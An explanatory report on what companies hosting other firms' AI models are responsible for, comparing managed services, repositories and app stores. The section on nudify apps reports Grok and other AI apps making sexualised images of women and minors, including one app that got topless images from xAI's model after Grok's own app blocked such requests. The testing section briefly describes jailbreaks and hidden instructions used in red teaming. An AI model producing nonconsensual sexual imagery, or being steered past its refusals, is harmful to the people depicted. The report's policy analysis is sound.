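# What Companies That Host Other Companies' AI Models Are Responsible For

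## What is a model host, and what can it see and control?

A model host is a company that runs or stores AI models made by others and gives customers or the public access to them. Some hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform, run models as a cloud service. A business picks a model from a catalogue, sends it text or images over the internet, and pays for what it uses. Other hosts, called repositories, store model files. The best known is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download a model. People can therefore use a model without ever dealing with the company that built it.

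An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them. Training sets the numbers. To answer a prompt (whatever the user sends in), a computer loads the weights and calculates an output, a step called inference. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this, so a model's builder can let someone else run it. A company that runs inference on its own machines handles every prompt and answer, so it can read them, filter them or stop the service. A company that only distributes the file learns that someone downloaded it and almost nothing after that.

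Three parties are involved besides the host. The developer is the company or person that built the model, or altered it and published the result. The customer is a business or person with an account at the host, and the customer's own users are the end users. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant on its website and chooses a model by Mistral AI, a French developer, from Microsoft's catalogue. When a policyholder types a question, the insurer's software adds some instructions and sends the whole text to an internet address that Microsoft runs. Machines in a Microsoft data centre calculate an answer, and the insurer's software displays it on the page. As far as the policyholder can tell, only the insurer was involved. Microsoft knows who the insurer is, but knows only what the text contains about the policyholder. A company can also fill two of these roles at once. Microsoft is both developer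 and host of its own models, such as the Phi family, which it sells in the same catalogue.

### From shared code to model catalogues

Programmers shared code through central websites long before they shared AI models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) begins its history with SourceForge, which opened in 1999, and GitHub, which opened in 2008 and which Microsoft bought in 2018. Former Microsoft engineers founded Algorithmia in Seattle in 2013 as an early attempt to add a marketplace to this kind of site. Developers uploaded working algorithms, other companies' software called them over the internet, and Algorithmia took a fee on each call. In 2018 it had about 4,500 algorithms and 60,000 developers using them, and in 2021 DataRobot, a Boston AI firm, bought it. Today's cloud catalogues work roughly as Algorithmia did.

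Hugging Face started as a New York chatbot company in 2016. It then turned to giving researchers a free place to publish and download trained models, along with an open-source library, Transformers, that made those models easy to run. By August 2023 it hosted more than 300,000 models. Three years later it hosted more than 3 million and had over 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

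Hugging Face also runs models, so it doesn't fit neatly into one category. It sells a service that runs a customer's chosen model on Hugging Face's infrastructure, and it rents out hardware by the hour for small web applications. In 2022, the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model tuned on posts from an internet forum notorious for hateful content. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled both the page where visitors could try it in their browser and the button that deployed it in one click. Under that offer, Hugging Face would have kept storing the model but stopped running it for visitors. Its staff eventually blocked all access.

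The big cloud companies arrived later and grew fast. Microsoft began running other companies' models as a service in 2023, starting with Meta's Llama. Microsoft (2025) reports that its catalogue grew from more than 1,800 models in 2024 to more than 10,000 a year later. Microsoft's *Foundry Models* now advertises over 11,000, while Amazon Bedrock lists over a hundred. These counts are a poor guide to which host is larger, because Microsoft's includes many community models that it does not sell itself. Microsoft scans only some of its catalogue for security flaws.

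On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia is also the site's largest contributor of open models, with more than 500, so the purchase would let one developer own the site where its rivals publish. By late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. On 4 December the sale still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The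 department's questions are about competition, but Gorwa and Veale had already described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, also because so many models pass through one company.

### Five arrangements

"Hosting" covers at least five arrangements, which differ in who holds the weights, who can read the prompts and who can shut the model off. Microsoft Foundry offers several of them, so most of the detail here comes from its documents.

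A host can sell another company's model as its own product. Microsoft describes such models as "sold directly by Azure", its cloud business, and they include models from OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft runs them in its own environment and provides the support. It says that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or the other developers, and that the models do not connect to any service those developers operate. This is the purest form of a managed service, in which the host runs the model on its own machines and sells access through an interface.

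A host can also act as a storefront for a partner's model. The developer then writes the licence, sets the price and decides which countries the model is offered in. Microsoft's contracts class these models as "Non-Microsoft Products", and the developer is responsible for support. Microsoft usually still runs the machines, with the important exception of Anthropic's Claude models.

Under the third arrangement, the customer rents machines and puts the weights on them. The name for this in Foundry is "managed compute", which is a little misleading. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" version of Foundry, the weights go onto virtual machines dedicated to that customer, and the customer then manages the infrastructure.

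An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, for example on a laptop or in a private data centre. Under Microsoft's terms for model files downloaded from its catalogue, the customer chooses where to deploy the model and is responsible for how it processes data. A repository that hosts the weights can delete its own copy, but it has no access to the copies people have already downloaded.

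A router is an intermediary that passes each request on to one of several hosts running the same model, for instance whichever is cheapest or least busy at that moment. It needs no weights and no inference machines of its own. Two companies therefore handle the text, and the host at the far end may know only the router as its customer. (Foundry has a feature called "model router", but that one chooses between models and not between hosts.)

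| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the model | Who sees prompts | Whose terms bind the customer | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host sells the model as its own | Host, besides the developer | Host | Host | Host's, with the developer's added for some models | Host |
| Partner's model through the host's marketplace | Host; for Claude, Anthropic | Host; for Claude, Anthropic | Host; for Claude, Anthropic | Host's cloud terms and the developer's licence | Host, or the developer by withdrawing the offer |
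| Weights on rented machines | Customer, on the host's hardware | Customer | Customer | Host's cloud terms and the model's licence | Host, by closing the account |
| Files from a repository | Repository and everyone with a copy | Customer | Customer | The model's licence and the repository's site terms | Repository, for new downloads only |
| Requests through a router | The hosts behind the router | Those hosts | Router and the chosen host | Router's, plus any terms it passes on | Router, or a host that refuses its traffic |

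The column on prompts lists only the companies that handle the text as part of their role. A cloud company that owns the hardware under a customer's rented machine also has the prompts, in a sense, but a mixture of contract terms and technical barriers stops it from looking at them. Hosts' privacy documents mostly cover whether a host is permitted to read prompts, rather than whether it is able to. A host that promises not to read them gives up a means of catching misuse, but customers with confidential data often want that promise.

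### One request to Microsoft Foundry, by two routes

If the insurer picks a partner model, such as one from Cohere, which develops language models for business, it must first subscribe through Microsoft's online marketplace and accept Cohere's licence and price. Microsoft then sets up an internet address for the insurer's software to call. This arrangement is "serverless", meaning that the customer pays for use and doesn't have to manage servers.

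If content filtering is on, a separate Microsoft service screens each prompt, and then the model's answer, for certain kinds of harmful material. The model keeps no record of the exchange. Microsoft acts as the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. It promises not to share prompts or outputs with the developer or train any model on them. It may share the customer's contact details and transaction data, including the volume of use. Cohere can therefore find out that an insurer is buying a lot of its model, but not what the insurer's policyholders are asking, so it would have no way of noticing if one of them were using the assistant to draft fraudulent claims.

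Now suppose the insurer switches to Claude. Its staff sign in through the same Microsoft account, the charge appears on the same bill, and its software still calls a Microsoft address. But Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, both "Anthropic-operated". Some Claude models can run on Microsoft's infrastructure. All of them can run on Anthropic's, and the most capable ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, run only there.

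The first option is unusual because Microsoft owns the machines but Anthropic monitors the prompts. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Microsoft's hardware receives the request and performs the inference, while Microsoft's documentation names Anthropic as the seller and operator. Microsoft's launch announcement of June 2026 also says that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor". When Anthropic's safety systems flag a prompt, the flagged content stays in storage on Microsoft's infrastructure for Anthropic to review. The scores those systems assign, along with identifiers and billing data, go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. A regulator who knew only that the prompt went to Microsoft's data centre would wrongly assume that Microsoft was checking it.

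Under the second option, Microsoft provides the sign-in, access controls and invoice, but does not store or run the model. It is a host only in the loose sense that its customers reach Claude through it.

Microsoft also leaves more of the safety work for Claude to others. Its guide to Claude from May 2026, when the models were still in preview, told customers to set up their own content filtering because Foundry had none built in for Claude. Microsoft said access to Claude Mythos Preview, the most sensitive model at the time, was "solely at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic also keeps prompts to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days on every platform that offers the model, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Anthropic has kept nearly all the powers that a developer has over a model on its own website, whereas Cohere, in the earlier case, sold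 through the same catalogue but handed its model over and received sales figures.

### Shared responsibility and stacked terms

Cloud companies have long described their relations with customers as "shared responsibility", a term that originally referred to security. The provider is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the network, and the customer is responsible for the passwords, data and software that it puts on top. A burglary at the data centre is therefore the provider's failure, while a database that the customer leaves open to the internet is the customer's. AI models add a third party, the developer. They also add a kind of failure that the original division does not assign to anyone, in which everything works as designed and the model helps someone do harm.

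Even the people who run these services can find it hard to state who is responsible for what. Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked on Microsoft's support forum what Anthropic keeps of the prompts that Foundry customers send to Claude. A Microsoft moderator replied that the case "involves a shared-responsibility model between Microsoft and Anthropic", in which Microsoft managed identity, billing and the interface, and Anthropic handled the prompts and outputs. The moderator said that no single document set out how long Anthropic kept them, because that depended on both companies' terms and on commercial agreements between the two that might not be public. Customers should not assume, the moderator added, that nobody kept their data. This exchange took place in April 2026, before Claude could run on Microsoft's infrastructure, and Anthropic's later documentation is clearer about where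 it stores flagged content.

The rules on what customers may do with a model are layered in a similar way. A customer's agreement with Microsoft governs its use of Foundry as a whole, and Microsoft adds terms from the developer for certain models. Anyone who uses xAI's Grok models there must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and the terms make xAI an "intended third-party beneficiary", a status in contract law that lets a company enforce an agreement it did not sign. Meta has the same right over Llama. The Llama terms prohibit military and nuclear uses, among others, and require any customer with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission first. Customers based in the European Union may not use the Llama models that handle images as well as text, but this restriction does not apply to end users of a customer's product. Mistral AI's terms also prohibit some uses, but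 they contain no clause that gives Mistral AI a third-party right to enforce them.

Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, extends its requirements furthest down the supply chain. A customer that builds its models into an app must bind the app's end users to terms that protect Black Forest Labs at least as well as the customer's own terms with the company. The customer must also filter or review images before they go out, and monitor for abuse by examining prompts, outputs and account behaviour.

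It is unclear how a developer would use these rights. All of these terms apply to models that Microsoft sells as its own, and the developers of those models don't receive the prompts. xAI can enforce its policy against a Foundry customer, but it would presumably have to learn of a breach from Microsoft, a complaint or the news. Microsoft is better placed to see the prompts, but it usually sees them as traffic from one business account, which may serve ten people or ten million. Black Forest Labs' terms make the customer responsible for cutting off an end user at once if Black Forest Labs "reasonably suspects" that person of breaking the rules. The customer also gives up any claim against Black Forest Labs over inadequate content filtering. Most of the daily work of policing end users then falls to the app's owner, who may be the only party able to tell them apart.

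## Why should a host answer for a model it did not build, and are app stores or content platforms a good comparison?

When a model causes harm, its host can point out that someone else built it and a third party decided what to use it for. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems, which teams usually build, often using components made by others.

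Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that cloud services have made it harder to assign responsibility for a system that many people helped to build. Those people now work for separate companies, and each company keeps control of its own component while renting it to the next. Each company knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but little about the rest of the chain. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". A developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and a customer cannot inspect how the developer trained it, so often no single company knows enough about both to judge the risk.

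Cobbe and colleagues still think that somebody should be accountable. They want accountability to follow what each company does for the others, with particular attention to the few companies that many others depend on, primarily Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all hosts. The paper does not propose specific duties for them, though, and later work does not always treat hosting as a separate role. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the chain into developers, companies that fine-tune a model, companies that build it into a product, and organisations that use the product. The list omits companies that only serve someone else's model. But Teichmann's four reasons for giving a party duties also apply to hosts: control over the system, ability to foresee harm, benefit from the system, and capability to prevent the harm.

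### Control, knowledge, profit and cost

A company that runs a managed service can block a prompt, suspend a customer or withdraw a model from everyone at once. Cobbe and colleagues contrast this with software vendors in the 1990s, who claimed ownership rights over their programs but denied responsibility for what the programs did. Those vendors had little practical control over a copy once it was sold. A cloud company keeps control because the software stays on its machines. Its standard terms let it change or cancel a service at will, and they also disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. It seems that a company with this much control should have some duty to use it.

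A host controls access to a model but not what the model learned, which limits the duties its control can justify. Under a draft of the EU's AI Act, a company that put a bought-in model to an unplanned use could have been held responsible for how someone else had trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues objected that such a company could never comply and would have a reason to pretend that it had. A law that made Amazon vouch for the training data of every model on Bedrock would probably have a similar result, adding paperwork without improving the data. A host's control is a good reason for duties about whom to serve and when to stop. That reason is weaker for a repository, whose control ends when the model is downloaded. Teichmann gives a similar explanation for the AI Act's lighter treatment of open-weight developers, which is that the burden shifts to whoever uses the weights once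 they are released.

A host's knowledge depends partly on what it chooses to look at. A managed service handles traffic from thousands of customers, so it could notice the same scam script coming from ten accounts that seem unrelated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that companies in a supply chain tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. A host at least sees part of these interactions.

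The usual objection to holding hosts responsible is that the developer knows the model better, which is true for many faults. Teichmann notes that if a language model sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, the developer can detect and reduce the problem far more easily than anyone downstream. Customers with confidential data also have good reason to want a host that does not read their prompts. If a host had a duty to act only once it knew of misuse, it would have another reason not to look. Lawmakers have to either require hosts to do some monitoring or accept that hosts will not know about much of the misuse.

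Cobbe and colleagues mention "know your customer" checks, borrowed from banking, as a partial solution. Before opening an account, the host would find out who the customer is and what it plans to do, without having to read its traffic. In 2023 they found that providers of AI services typically made few such checks, if any. The checks would also cover only a step or two of the chain, so Microsoft would learn about the insurer but nothing about the policyholder.

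Teichmann compares the argument from profit to the "polluter pays" principle. A host that earns money on every request should bear some of the cost when requests do harm, which would give it a reason to prevent that harm. This seems fair, but the same argument applies to everyone else in the chain who profits, including the company that supplies the electricity. Cobbe and colleagues would leave out supporting services that do not meaningfully affect the outcome. They suggest focusing on the parts of a chain that nobody could replace without changing its effects.

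That test works poorly when many hosts offer the same model. If twenty companies run the same open-weight model, each can say that a customer it turned away would just go to another host. If all twenty reason this way, nobody turns anyone away. The test works better when one host has a model that its rivals lack.

The last argument comes from the economics of law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) warns that small firms selling AI products may lack the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk. Calabresi's argument supports making hosts liable because a host can build one filter for ten thousand customers, most of whom could not build their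 own.

A developer can sometimes do even better by fixing a fault once for every host. So the party that can most easily address a harm varies with the type of harm. The developer is the obvious choice for a flaw in the weights, and a hospital is the only party that can check a diagnostic tool against its own patients. The host is better placed to act when one customer is misusing an otherwise sound model, or when an anonymous user has altered a model and uploaded it, since a regulator may then be unable to find anyone else. Brown also wants problems that customers discover to be reported back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. A host already deals with both customers and suppliers, so it can pass on these reports with little effort.

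Some lawyers would avoid this sorting through strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, the many-hands problem has already prompted such arguments. Plaintiffs would be tempted to sue a large host because it has money and is easy to find. But a host that had to pay for every harm, preventable or not, would presumably list only models from developers rich enough to reimburse it.

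### Private gatekeepers

Any duty to refuse a model gives the host a reason to decide what other people may use. Hosts already make such decisions, and Gorwa and Veale describe one that went badly. In 2023 Hugging Face disabled a model that apparently let users generate songs in an imitation of the voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Its staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of a software component behind the model. The satire may have been illegal in China, but many other countries would treat it as legitimate political expression.

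Hugging Face published the takedown request with parts blacked out. After journalists reported on the case, it restored some of the text and said a rightsholder had made the request. It is still unclear whether Chinese officials had applied pressure. A related repository disappeared without a published request. Its name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi. GitHub had received a very similar demand from Beijing in 2021 and apparently declined to remove the material worldwide.

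Another worry is that a host may remove content to protect its owner. Also in 2021, GitHub took down code that demonstrated an attack on Exchange, the email server software made by Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Removing it was defensible on safety grounds, because hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. But security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists, and some of them suspected that Microsoft was protecting itself. GitHub later adopted a narrower rule, aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, people will have similar suspicions whenever the site removes a rival's model.

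Hugging Face and GitHub acted under licences and policies they had chosen to enforce, so hosts would keep this power even if they had no legal duties. The objection is strongest against vague duties, which would give hosts more excuses to remove things. A law that set narrow grounds for removal and made hosts publish their reasons would probably leave them with less discretion than they have now.

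### Both content and tool

A host that accepts a duty still has to work out what kind of thing it is judging. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both content and a tool, and is therefore harder to govern than an ordinary post or program.

Models contain content fairly literally. Researchers test a language model for memorisation by giving it the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words. GPT-J, the open-weight model on which Kilcher built GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale reason that if anyone can extract a passage with a simple prompt, storing the model is much like storing the passage in a compressed file. The host should then face the same liability for the passage. In most legal systems, that liability would begin when someone notifies the host and it fails to act.

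A model can also produce material that appeared nowhere in its training data, which Gorwa and Veale call "semantic reconstruction". A text model can assemble a biography of a private person from facts scattered over many pages. An audio model can reproduce a person's voice saying words they never spoke. A host usually has no access to the training data, and even if it did, searching the data would not reliably reveal such abilities.

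British law shows how hard it is to separate a model from the images it can produce. Its ban on indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children extends to data "capable of conversion" into one. Gorwa and Veale think that some generative models would fall under this definition, but they cannot say when a model becomes legally equivalent to an image it could produce. It might be when somebody publishes a prompt that produces the image, or as soon as the model is able to produce it. On the second reading, a great many general-purpose image models would be at risk of falling under the ban.

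A model is a tool that can do things no single post can. A hateful message hurts the people who read it, and Kilcher's model wrote more than 30,000 of them. A host can judge a tool by its maker's stated purpose, by how people have used it, or by what it could do. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to legal tests of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

Stated purpose is the easiest to check, because the host only has to read the model's name and description, but it is also easy to get around. GitHub has hosted faceswap, a program that replaces one person's face with another's in videos, for years. Its makers state that it is not for "inappropriate content", although some of them worked on it from anonymous accounts, apparently because they expected misuse. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women from photographs and had no respectable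 stated purpose. Several copies were on the site in 2023. Both programs could be used for abuse, and what their makers said about them seems to explain much of the difference in how GitHub treated them.

A host that judged models by their potential use would have to reject most of its catalogue, because almost any capable model could do harm. Judging them by actual use requires evidence, and a repository has little because people run the models on their own machines. Hugging Face's 2023 content policy mixed approaches. It restricted some content for what its makers had "designed" it to do, some for how people had "used" it, and anything that "promotes" various harms, which could refer to either design or use.

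A model is harder to check than a social media post, which moderators can see as its readers will, or a toaster, which safety inspectors can test by using it. A model has no fixed output and no fixed list of uses. A managed service can avoid part of this difficulty by checking each answer as the model produces it, without deciding whether the model as a whole is dangerous. A repository has to make that decision, usually with less information. This difference is probably the best reason for giving the two kinds of host different duties.

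### How app stores control what they sell

App stores are a natural comparison, since Apple and Google also distribute software that other companies made and take a share of the revenue. Developers must first register an account and prove their identity. The store then uses automated tests and human reviewers to check each app before listing it, and it reviews new versions too. If the store later finds a breach of its rules, it can remove the listing or close the developer's account.

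An app store's operator can also disable copies that people have already installed. An iPhone app carries a digital signature that depends on a certificate from Apple, and if Apple revokes the certificate, the phone can block the app from opening. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook used for apps it gave to its own employees, and those apps stopped working. On Android phones, Google's Play Protect service scans for harmful apps and can disable or delete them.

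App stores have all these powers, so they look like a good case for making intermediaries responsible. "Nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked or nearly so, are a relevant test of how well the powers work. Both stores' rules prohibit sexual material, and Google's specifically ban "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing".

### What happened with nudify apps

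In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the people in the pictures were minors. Three Democratic US senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove X and the separate Grok app from their app stores. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from editing people into revealing clothes. Both apps were still in both stores near the end of the month.

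By then the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* had shown that the problem was much wider than Grok. Researchers at the project, an American watchdog group, searched Google's and Apple's app stores for words like "nudify". They tested the results, along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC, on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They found 64 apps that could undress the woman in a picture, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both.

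People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share could have been as much as about $35 million. The download figure is a poor measure of how often people made such images, because most of the apps also do harmless things. The count of apps is also broad, because it includes some that would only put a woman in a bikini.

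Apple and Google declined to comment to the researchers, but both removed apps within days. Apple told CNBC it had removed 28 of the apps (the Tech Transparency Project counted 27) and had warned other developers. Google removed 31.

Three months later the group tried again, testing the top ten results for seven search terms. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, 18 of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store could undress women, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. Both stores also helped people find such apps by running advertisements for them among the results, and when the researchers typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, it suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Across the two stores, 31 of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to use them.

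Apple removed 15 apps this time and again declined to comment. Google removed seven, and its spokesperson said that "when violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate". That describes a response to complaints, but Google also reviews apps before it lists them.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities got a worse result when they tested only face-swapping apps. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that 109 of the 155 apps could make nude images of people without their consent, and another 16 refused some attempts but not all. The other 30 presumably blocked every attempt, so a developer can evidently offer face-swapping without allowing such images. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, blamed the makers of the underlying models for not designing them to prevent this use, and the app developers and stores for not taking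 the necessary precautions.

In May 2026 a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked US state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies. In its letter, the coalition accused the stores of "driving and profiting from" the abuse, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the coalition. This argument from benefit is stronger here than it would be for a passive supplier, because the stores sold advertising for the apps as well as taking a commission.

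The reviewers probably missed so many apps partly because they faced the difficulty that Gorwa and Veale describe. An app that claims to undress people is easy to spot, but most of these were presented as video makers, face-swappers or virtual dressing rooms, and their output depended on what the user typed. The iPhone version of an app called WonderSnap refused to show a woman topless but then agreed to show her dancing in a bikini, so a reviewer who had tried only the first prompt would have passed it.

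By April, Grok's own app was blocking the researchers' attempts to undress women. But another app in Apple's store, Uncensored AI, sent its pictures to Grok's developer, xAI, for processing and returned a topless image. The app's developer in Tokyo told the Tech Transparency Project that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and then tightened the app's moderation settings. This is an example of the accountability horizon, because Apple had reviewed an app whose behaviour came from a model on another company's servers, and the app's own developer did not know what that model could do.

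App review seems to have some effect once someone complains. DreamFace and RemakeFace, two popular apps that had produced nudity in January, produced nothing more revealing than bikinis when the researchers retested them. The evidence suggests that removal and warnings work on the apps that outsiders identify, but that review before listing misses many others. A model host that copied app review would be applying it to the kind of software on which it performs worst.

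### Where the comparisons break

Apple and Google can disable an installed app because they also control the phone's operating system. A repository doesn't control the computers to which people download models, so it can't disable those copies. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, tightened its rules on pictures of real people in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading models that generate images of celebrities in case the site removed them. Anyone who keeps such a copy can continue to make new images with it.

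A managed service has more control over a model than an app store has over an app, because customers never hold a copy of the model. It can also see more of how the model is used, whereas Apple reviews an app and then has little idea what people type into it. The app store is a closer match for a marketplace that sells access to a model running on the developer's own servers, as Microsoft does with some of the Claude models.

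Social platforms mostly let people post first and deal with problems afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act broadly allows this, making a platform liable for illegal material only if the platform knows about it and fails to act. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects platforms from most claims over what users post. This approach depends on strangers seeing a post and reporting it. It works reasonably well for model repositories, where strangers can see the listings, at least when a model's description reveals the problem. It hardly works for a managed service, because each answer goes to one customer and perhaps one end user, and nobody will report a harmful answer if that user wanted it.

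Audience size is also a poor measure of a repository's importance, because a model reaches most people through the few developers who download it and build it into something. Some platform laws reserve their strictest duties for sites with very large numbers of users, and Gorwa and Veale point out that repositories therefore tend to fall below the thresholds.

An app store checks the identity of developers, and a similar check would help a repository trace the person who uploaded a harmful model. Such checks do not always make developers reachable. When the Tech Transparency Project emailed the developers of two apps in Apple's store, the emails bounced. A managed service has a greater need to know who its customers are, and app stores are a poor guide to that. Hugging Face can require people to share contact details before they download certain models, but it did not verify those details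 when Gorwa and Veale examined it, and they called the result "friction theatre".

The table below compares the usual practice of each kind of host, and individual companies differ.

| | Review before listing | View of use | Ability to recall | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Reviews apps and their updates | Sees downloads, payments and complaints, but little of what users do inside an app | Can delist an app and sometimes disable installed copies | Checks the developer's identity |
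| Social platform | Mostly none, apart from automated scans | Sees posts and how people respond to them | Can delete a post, but not copies saved elsewhere | Often only an email address or phone number |
| Managed service | Chooses which models to offer | Handles all prompts and answers, but may have promised not to read them | Can stop serving a model to everyone at once | Has the customer's billing details, but in 2023 rarely checked its purpose |
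| Repository | Mostly none, apart from automated scans | Sees downloads, but not use on other machines | Can stop new downloads only | Has an account name and contact details, usually unverified |

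## What does a host test before it offers a model?

A host has the most freedom to act before it lists a model, because no customer depends on the model yet. The checks a model must pass before listing, and any limits on who may use it, make up a listing gate. A gate can be as light as reviewing the developer's paperwork or as strict as approving customers one at a time.

### What each check can detect

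The cheapest check is to read the developer's model card or system card, a document that describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what it is unsuitable for. This can expose a developer that has published no safety tests. It cannot show whether the tests were any good, and a host may accept a form with many of the boxes empty. On Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, the catalogue page for a model by Elon Musk's company xAI, the words "The provider has not supplied this information" appear under training time, model architecture and several other headings. Microsoft sells the model anyway. (Hosts may also scan model files for malware, but that reveals nothing about how a model answers.)

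A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Microsoft's safety ranking relies mainly on HarmBench, a benchmark made up of requests for help with things like hacking, chemical weapons and harassment. Microsoft sends each request to the model unaltered and calculates the share that produce a harmful answer. It switches off its own content filters, so the result describes the model alone, not the filtered service most customers would get.

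A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a host can use it to find a model that is much worse than the rest. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists HarmBench scores from November 2025 on a scale where 1 is safest. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40. But Grok 4 did well on the other four tests in the set and its average was 0.84, so a host that looked only at averages could have missed its low HarmBench score.

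A benchmark also misses whatever its questions leave out. The original HarmBench test wrapped its requests in 16 kinds of attack designed to get around a model's refusals, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Stanford's and Microsoft's versions use the plain requests, so a model can score well on them and still give in to such an attack. The Stanford lab also classes the test as saturated, which generally means that the best models score too close to the top for it to separate them. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025), published when Microsoft launched its ranking, concedes that such benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is in practice.

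Adversarial testing, or red teaming, can find failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. Testers try to make the model misbehave, adjusting their approach as they learn what works. They might use a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past the model's refusals, or hide instructions in a document the model will read. But the results depend on the testers' skill and time, and a team that finds nothing has not shown the model is safe.

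Microsoft offers its customers an automated test in which one AI model invents attacks and another grades the responses, but tells them not to rely on it alone. The test works best in English, and its measure of hateful content does not currently cover disability or religion. Microsoft compared the grader with human judges only on single exchanges, so it may be less reliable on long conversations.

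Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could help someone do if it didn't refuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 54% of questions on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against a human baseline of 22%. It also solved 53% of a set of hacking exercises without guidance. xAI ran these tests without safeguards, which could have hidden the model's abilities. Results like these are a reason for a host not to rely on the model's refusals alone. They are weaker evidence that the model would help a real attacker, because many of the biology and chemistry questions are multiple-choice, unlike laboratory work. xAI also thinks the human baselines probably underestimate how well real specialists would do.

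In a limited preview, the host gives a few chosen customers the model before everyone else. These customers use it for real work, so they may run into problems that testers did not foresee. They are unlikely to include anyone who wants to write malware, so a preview with no reported problems is weak evidence that people won't deliberately misuse the model after release.

Default filters act only once people are using a model, which lets a host list a model that did badly in tests. Microsoft's standard filters screen for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. They do not target cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security, the subjects of most dangerous-capability tests. In the classic version of Foundry, Microsoft lets customers switch filtering off for individual deployments.

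A host can instead vet customers and offer the model only to those it approves. Vetting keeps out people who won't identify themselves or have no plausible reason to want the model. It can't reveal how an approved customer's employees will use the model later, or prevent someone from stealing a password.

### Microsoft's two tiers

Microsoft tests only some of the models in its catalogue. It says it has evaluated the models "sold directly by Azure" against its Responsible AI standards, its internal rules for AI products. All other models, including Anthropic's and the open models from Hugging Face, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". These partner and community models make up the "vast majority" of the catalogue, and Microsoft says their providers typically validate them.

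Customers can find both kinds of model in the same place. The cards for direct models are labelled "Direct from Azure". A short explanation after the label mentions a single licence, unified billing and support, but not safety testing. A customer who notices the label might mistake it for a safety mark.

A model's tier depends on who sells it, not on how risky it is. Grok 4 is in the evaluated tier and Claude is not, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than twice as high on HarmBench. The "not evaluated" label covers both Claude, for which Anthropic publishes long system cards, and hobbyists' models from Hugging Face, which may have had no safety testing. Microsoft's statement is accurate for both, but it doesn't help customers tell them apart.

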